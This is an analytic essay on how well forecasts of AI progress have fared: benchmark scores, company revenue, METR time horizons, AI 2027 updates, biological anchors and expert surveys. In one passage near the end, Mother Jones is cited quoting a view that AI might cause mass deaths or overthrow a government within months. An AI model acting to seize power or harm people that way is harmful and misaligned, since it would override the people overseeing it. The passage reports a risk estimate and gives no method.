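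On Cybench, an outdated starting value had the opposite effect. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers gave 35% as the best score because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same growth in the odds of success, their median forecast would have been about 71% instead of 62%, removing nearly half of the 20-point error. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts were also too low because some respondents thought the benchmark looked hard and didn't extend its past trend, and because many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that could attract scrutiny.

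The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and the statistical forecast of 87% by Pimpale and colleagues was too high by almost the same amount. Epoch AI was puzzled by the result and doubted that flawed problems explained it, although OpenAI's later audit found more flaws than Epoch AI had assumed. Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% by April 2026, so the 7-point error amounted to a delay of less than four months. By contrast, the forecasters who predicted 52% on MATH for 2025 were wrong by three years.

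The other two benchmark results are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting value and the outcome don't measure quite the same thing.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average squared error of these forecasts is

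(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents by, and the grading also required judgement. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest had expected the question about weapons to end without a clear answer.

### Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected

The worst forecast in the survey was for revenue. At the end of 2025, the three companies' combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was nearly twice the median forecast.

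The starting value of $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Revenue then grew 4.75-fold in 2025, whereas a forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times from the value in the survey. The size of the miss is therefore

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting value accounts for about half of the error and underestimated growth for the other half.

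Extending each company's past growth would have given a much better forecast, even from the old figures. According to AI Digest, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that rate it would have reached about $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's rose from about $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. At that rate it would have reached about $6 billion by the end of 2025, for a combined total of nearly $25 billion. Many respondents instead assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. OpenAI itself had projected revenue of only $11.6 billion for all of 2025, which may have made higher forecasts seem unreasonable.

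Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, also expected revenue to triple and predicted about $17 billion. Her median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, which already looks too low because unconfirmed figures reported for Anthropic and OpenAI by September add up to about $135 billion.

If revenue measures usefulness, these results show that models became useful faster than people with either short or long timelines expected. That complicates a popular view of AI progress. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models keep getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, since customers may pay for tools that they hope will become useful.

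### When people did better than simple rules

Extrapolating a past trend can be more accurate than asking a crowd of informed people, as it was for revenue, but it can also be less accurate. The table compares forecasts with two simple rules. For benchmarks, "past rate continues" means that the odds of success keep growing at their recent pace. For revenue, it means the calculation above.

| Quantity | No change | Past rate continues | People's forecast | Outcome |
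|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 50% | About 95% | Slightly above the outcome (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 97% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion | $25 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern, end of 2025 | 0.45% | About 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

In the first three rows, people forecast something between no change and a continuation of the past rate. This worked well for the benchmarks, where the past rate came from a short, unusually fast period. On MATH, for example, the past rate depended almost entirely on Minerva, and nobody should have expected a jump of that size every year. For revenue, the same caution made the forecast worse because growth sped up.

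Public concern is the only row where people expected a change that past data showed no sign of. Some respondents predicted that job losses and fears about safety would quickly make AI a major political issue. The share of Americans naming technology as the most important problem rose, but a forecast of no change would have been about eight times closer to the outcome than the median forecast was.

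This comparison unfairly favors the rules, because it is easy to choose a sensible rule once the outcome is known. A forecaster in December 2024 could have measured the past rate of progress on SWE-bench over a different few months and made a different forecast.

### Which past rate to extend

The choice of which past trend to extend makes a large difference to forecasts of AI systems' time horizon at the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours, close to what the trend since 2019 implied. A doubling every four months, the middle of METR's range for recent progress, would have given about 47 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance to a horizon of more than 40 hours.

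Cotra revised her forecast in March, after METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. METR had 19 tasks that it estimated would take people longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She guessed that the horizon on such tasks would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, more than four times her January median.

The revised number is close to an extrapolation of a newer trend. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February, the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update gives about 96 hours by the end of December. But the forecast changed fourfold in seven weeks, mostly because of one noisy measurement, which shows that the January figure was unreliable. Cotra may have overreacted to that measurement, as respondents to the AI Digest survey did to o3's FrontierMath score.

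The Forecasting Research Institute is collecting a longer record. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whose forecasts the institute will follow for three years. The institute had to correct its first report because of an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict how the panel would later answer. Forecasts of a panel's own answers are hard to grade, because they can come true even if the panel is wrong about AI.

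In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress, although many of the panel's forecasts are for years still far off.

### Forecasts in the form of stories

In August 2021, the month Steinhardt's contest began, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's development. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

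Kokotajlo wrote the story more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, chatbots attract great excitement by 2023 and earn enough to pay for their training, which costs over $100 million. By 2025 developers focus less on making models bigger and more on running them for longer before they answer, in groups that check one another's work. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. He also expected the United States and China to clash over chip exports, but in 2024 rather than 2022, when it happened.

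Other parts of Kokotajlo's forecast were wrong. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet so thoroughly that political groups would use separate technology, which didn't happen. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but now puts the number in the billions.

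Kokotajlo correctly predicted the sequence of chatbots, longer reasoning and agents, which is impressive because extending a benchmark curve wouldn't have produced it. He says he reached it by asking what someone could do next with each new technology. But this is one story, and people remember it in 2026 because so much of it came true. A fair test of the method would also count the forgotten stories from 2021. Many of Kokotajlo's claims are also vague, and he acknowledges that his predictions about factories weren't precise enough to grade properly.

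Kokotajlo and his co-authors made their next scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), easier to check by including more numbers. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each measure had moved with the pace they had predicted. Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure they got by weighting each category equally, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. It is reassuring that they chose the less flattering summary. By every average, progress was slower than the scenario predicted.

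The grades for *AI 2027*'s descriptions of events call for more caution. The group considered most of these descriptions on schedule, including one that it admitted was already true when it published the scenario. It also recorded a clear miss on the leading AI company's lead, which *AI 2027* put at three to nine months. The group judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most.

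The pace calculation doesn't show whether the scenario was better than a simple trend. A forecast of half the growth it predicted would also have been wrong, but by less. During 2025, the AI Futures Project came to expect slower progress, but in early 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier again, partly because of METR's new measurements.

### Do forecasters usually underestimate progress?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but not as consistently as many people who follow AI believe. The benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, as were the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, and almost everyone underestimated revenue. However, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 AI questions, from a set that began in 2019, and found no overall bias towards predicting progress too slow or too fast. When forecasts were too optimistic,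 they tended to miss by a lot.

In her forecasts for 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, where o3's jump came a week after her forecast, but she greatly underestimated revenue. Someone who had raised their benchmark forecasts because scores in 2022 were surprisingly high would have made them less accurate on most of these questions.

Some of the apparent bias arises because scores on new benchmarks start low. Researchers design these benchmarks to be hard, so early forecasts are usually low too, which leaves far more room for the result to be above the forecast than below it. A forecast of 12.7%, for example, can be at most 12.7 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. The reverse is true of high forecasts. A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could have been at most 12 points too low.

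The direction of forecasting errors seems to depend more on what is being forecast than on a general bias. AI companies work hard to raise benchmark scores and sales, and both have often risen faster than expected. Factories, public opinion and political behaviour depend on many people outside AI, and forecasters who expect fast technical progress have tended to overestimate how much these would change. AI systems' resistance to deliberately altered images also improved less than Steinhardt's forecasters predicted, even though it is a technical problem and was part of the same forecasting contest as the MATH benchmark.

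Accuracy also depends on who makes the forecasts. Judging by informal conversations, Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers would have predicted the 2022 scores even less accurately than the Hypermind forecasters did. A year later, experts who wrote down probabilities in the institute's tournament did better than the superforecasters there. Steinhardt thinks part of the difference came from effort, because people think harder about a formal forecast with a small reward than they do in casual conversation. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also understand the subject better than those who don't. Even so, many set their ranges too narrow, a common mistake among inexperienced forecasters.

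Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that organisers can learn which kinds of forecaster to trust about more distant ones. These would help, but the results so far suggest that they won't settle the larger disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree closely on next year's scores and still differ by decades on when machines will outperform humans, because they disagree about how much those scores mean.

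## What do the trends say about when far more capable systems will arrive?

An exponential trend gives a date once the forecaster has chosen a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold:

waiting time = log₂(threshold / starting value) × doubling time

The starting value and the doubling time can come from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. It also shows the dates for a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

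| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One-year tasks, 50% success | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| One-year tasks, 50% success, real work | 9.0 | May 2029 | November 2031 |
| One-year tasks, 80% success, real work | 12.4 | May 2030 | November 2033 |

The last two rows assume that horizons on real work are a tenth as long as on benchmarks, which adds 3.3 doublings. The last row also adds the 3.4 doublings between the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5.

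The starting value matters least. If Astra's true horizon is only 20 hours, every date in the faster column is less than four months later. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours, from the spring, gives almost the same dates. From 16 hours, a horizon of one working month is 3.4 doublings away, which takes 12 months at the faster pace or 24 at the slower one. A working year is 7.0 doublings away, which takes 25 or 49 months. Counting from April 2026, the faster pace again reaches a working year in May 2028.

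The predicted date depends at least as much on the threshold as on the doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays the predicted date for one-year tasks, in the second row, by 19 months. Moving from the easiest threshold to the hardest delays the date by about three years, even with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 12.4 doublings in the last row would take 26 months instead of 45. If each took 10% more, they would take 81 months. If doublings kept getting 10% shorter, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, which would only mean that the system's success rate never fell below 50%, however long the task.

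Past data can't settle which of these curves is right. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years, but thought slightly faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so the shape of a curve may come from the scale used to measure it.

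### How long a task is long enough?

METR's data don't show what time horizon a system needs to take over a profession. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to work this out for programming. It calls a system an automated coder if an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. On a steady exponential, that change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months of the 18-month revision.

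By August the group had become less sure, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimated how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. If AI now made engineers twice as fast and the milestone required ten times as fast, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 9, which takes about 3.2 doublings.

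This measure is closer to the milestone, but it often depends on engineers' estimates of their own speed. Those estimates can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, as they were in METR's 2025 trial, where developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Greenblatt expects time horizons to stop being very meaningful beyond about one month at 80% success, and doubts that good benchmarks for such long tasks will exist. That point is about 5.5 doublings beyond Astra's 40 hours at 50% success. For most of the last two rows of the table, therefore, nobody may be able to check whether the trend has continued.

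### Predictions that have already failed

People were predicting when human-level AI would arrive long before they had trends to extrapolate. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do, which had not happened by 1985.

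The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Both reached it on time or early, but the supercomputers that did so in the early 2000s were far from human-level intelligence. Moravec extrapolated the trend correctly but chose a threshold that didn't correspond to human-level intelligence. He also predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, and the deadline for that prediction is 2038.

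Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). In more than a third, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like other people's, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

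A forecast that human-level AI is always 20 years away can be reasonable. Someone who thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't already, will always give a median date 20 years ahead, and will be right to move that date back a year whenever a year passes without it. But under that belief, the chance of going 60 years without human-level AI is only one in eight, so the long wait is evidence against that belief.

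The record of failures also makes forecasters overall look more optimistic than they were. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must have been too early. Someone who predicted in 1965 that it would arrive in 2100 can't have failed yet, even if their reasons were poor.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was the most detailed attempt to replace guesses with a calculation. She wrote it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and by "transformative" she meant AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Moravec had asked how much computation a brain performs as it runs. Cotra asked how much it would take to train a system to a similar level, and when somebody could afford that. The forecast is the first year in which

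spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ training compute required

The requirement was by far the most uncertain part, so she considered several comparisons with biology. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning (roughly 10^9 seconds). At the high end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10^41 operations. Her other estimates fell between these two, and weighting them all gave a median date of around 2050.

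It is too early to check that date, but not some of the assumptions behind it. Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices held up well, but her assumption about algorithms did not. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, whereas later estimates for language models put the halving time at about eight months. Over ten years, halving every 2.5 years cuts the compute needed 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it more than 30,000-fold. GPT-4 also used about 20 times the compute of the 30-year lifetime anchor without becoming generally human-level, although Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

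In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Her reasons included continued progress from larger models and a somewhat lower threshold, since she had started to picture a system that could automate AI research itself. Kokotajlo's revision four years later also combined new evidence with a changed threshold.

### Surveys and Metaculus

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each.

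| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the columns is hard to defend. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow deployment doesn't justify the gap either, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The gap therefore mainly shows how much the answer depends on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

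Researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task barely moved from 2016 to 2022, even though GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models came out in that period. It then moved 13 years closer in one year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so researchers seem to have reacted more to a product they could use than to the trends that had made it possible.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecast time until general AI on Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weaker milestone requires a single system that can pass a conversational test, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger one's requirements include assembling a model car.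 A language model could transform office work without meeting either definition, especially if no one tests it on the game.

Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it. This agreement adds some credibility, but the methods are not very independent because the people behind them read one another's forecasts and watched the same models come out.

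### What it means when a forecast keeps moving

A good forecaster should change their mind when evidence arrives, but shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Anyone who expects to give human-level AI by 2040 a higher probability next year should raise it now. In symbols, with P for the probability of an event by a fixed date,

P(today) = expected value of P(tomorrow)

A single large revision is compatible with this rule, but a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. The forecasts from the surveys, Cotra's medians and Metaculus all moved to earlier dates over several years. They might still be too late, but anyone who moves the last survey's date another 13 years earlier is assuming that the same error will repeat.

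Frequent swings in both directions suggest overreaction instead. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a rational forecaster starts with probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the outcome is known. For someone who starts at 50%, falls to 20% and rises to 70%, the total is already 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 before the outcome is known, which is above the expected 0.25.

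Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario as reaching human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. At the start of 2026, his median for an automated coder was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in April, and by November he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027. He publishes every change, so his record is easier to criticise than those of people who revise their views in private. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* discussion on LessWrong, one commenter posted their own medians, revised them after more thought, and admitted that their views weren't "that stable on reflection".

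A median forecast that moves by 18 months in one quarter wasn't accurate to within a year. The new one probably isn't either, although none of this shows that it's wrong.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

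METR's report was their biggest reason. They inferred from it that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate from this and other evidence when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending AI's recent progress in choosing good research directions | July or September 2027 |
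| Extending staff members' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

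The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic. If the acceleration was a one-time gain, or if METR overestimated it, several of the dates would be too early.

The new date in the last row needs particular care because it comes from the few simulated futures that matched, which may not be the realistic ones. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast in August, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. Suppose the group had given a 10% chance to METR's method being badly biased upwards, and a biased method had a 40% chance of producing a figure this high. After seeing the figure, the odds that the method was biased would be 0.1 × 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.04, or slightly better than even. The 10% and 40% are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that the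 model itself was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked into that possibility but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

Others who follow the same evidence are a little more cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and found that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

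Cotra now says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a reasonable chance that AI will cause a disaster with mass deaths, or overthrow the government, within six months. Mother Jones found that even among people who worry about such risks, most think they are more likely to be a few years away.

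Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts in 2025, when it predicted that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei has described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction, tried to make it precise enough to check, and judged it unlikely to come true. Infobae reports that, as of October, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. A great deal would have to change in the next few months for the prediction to come true.

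The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the other end of the range, with its median expert putting artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the chance reaches 50% only after 2050. The definition is also demanding, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

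### What the disagreement is about

Differences in definition explain some of the range. A superhuman researcher could arrive years before a machine that can do every physical job, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2047 for the second could both be right. But definitions don't explain the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. Automating all white-collar work is at least roughly as hard as outperforming good professionals in every non-physical occupation, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could easily happen more than 20 years before the panel's date.

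A little of that gap arises because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and its forecasts allowed for governments or companies changing the pace of progress. Most of the gap must come from different views about how progress will continue and what benchmark scores mean for real work.

Disagreements about the threshold tend to shift the forecast by months or a few years. Naam argues that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real-world tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, but he points out that this is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is roughly two years. Someone who accepts all of his criticism of current ability, but expects performance on real work to improve as fast as performance on benchmarks, should still expect AI to do one-year tasks around the end of this decade.

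A sceptic who predicts a much later date has to expect a slower trend, and there are reasonable grounds for that. AI has done poorly on tasks that need judgement, some of the recent speed-up may have come from rising budgets, and reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of the compute indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, published in early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for the last of these reasons, but still suggested a median of about three years to human-level AI.

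The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks are consistent with the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time doubling every 3.5 months or every 19 months. If the trend continued, systems would reach 80% success on one-year tasks in spring 2030 at the faster rate and in early 2047 at the slower one.
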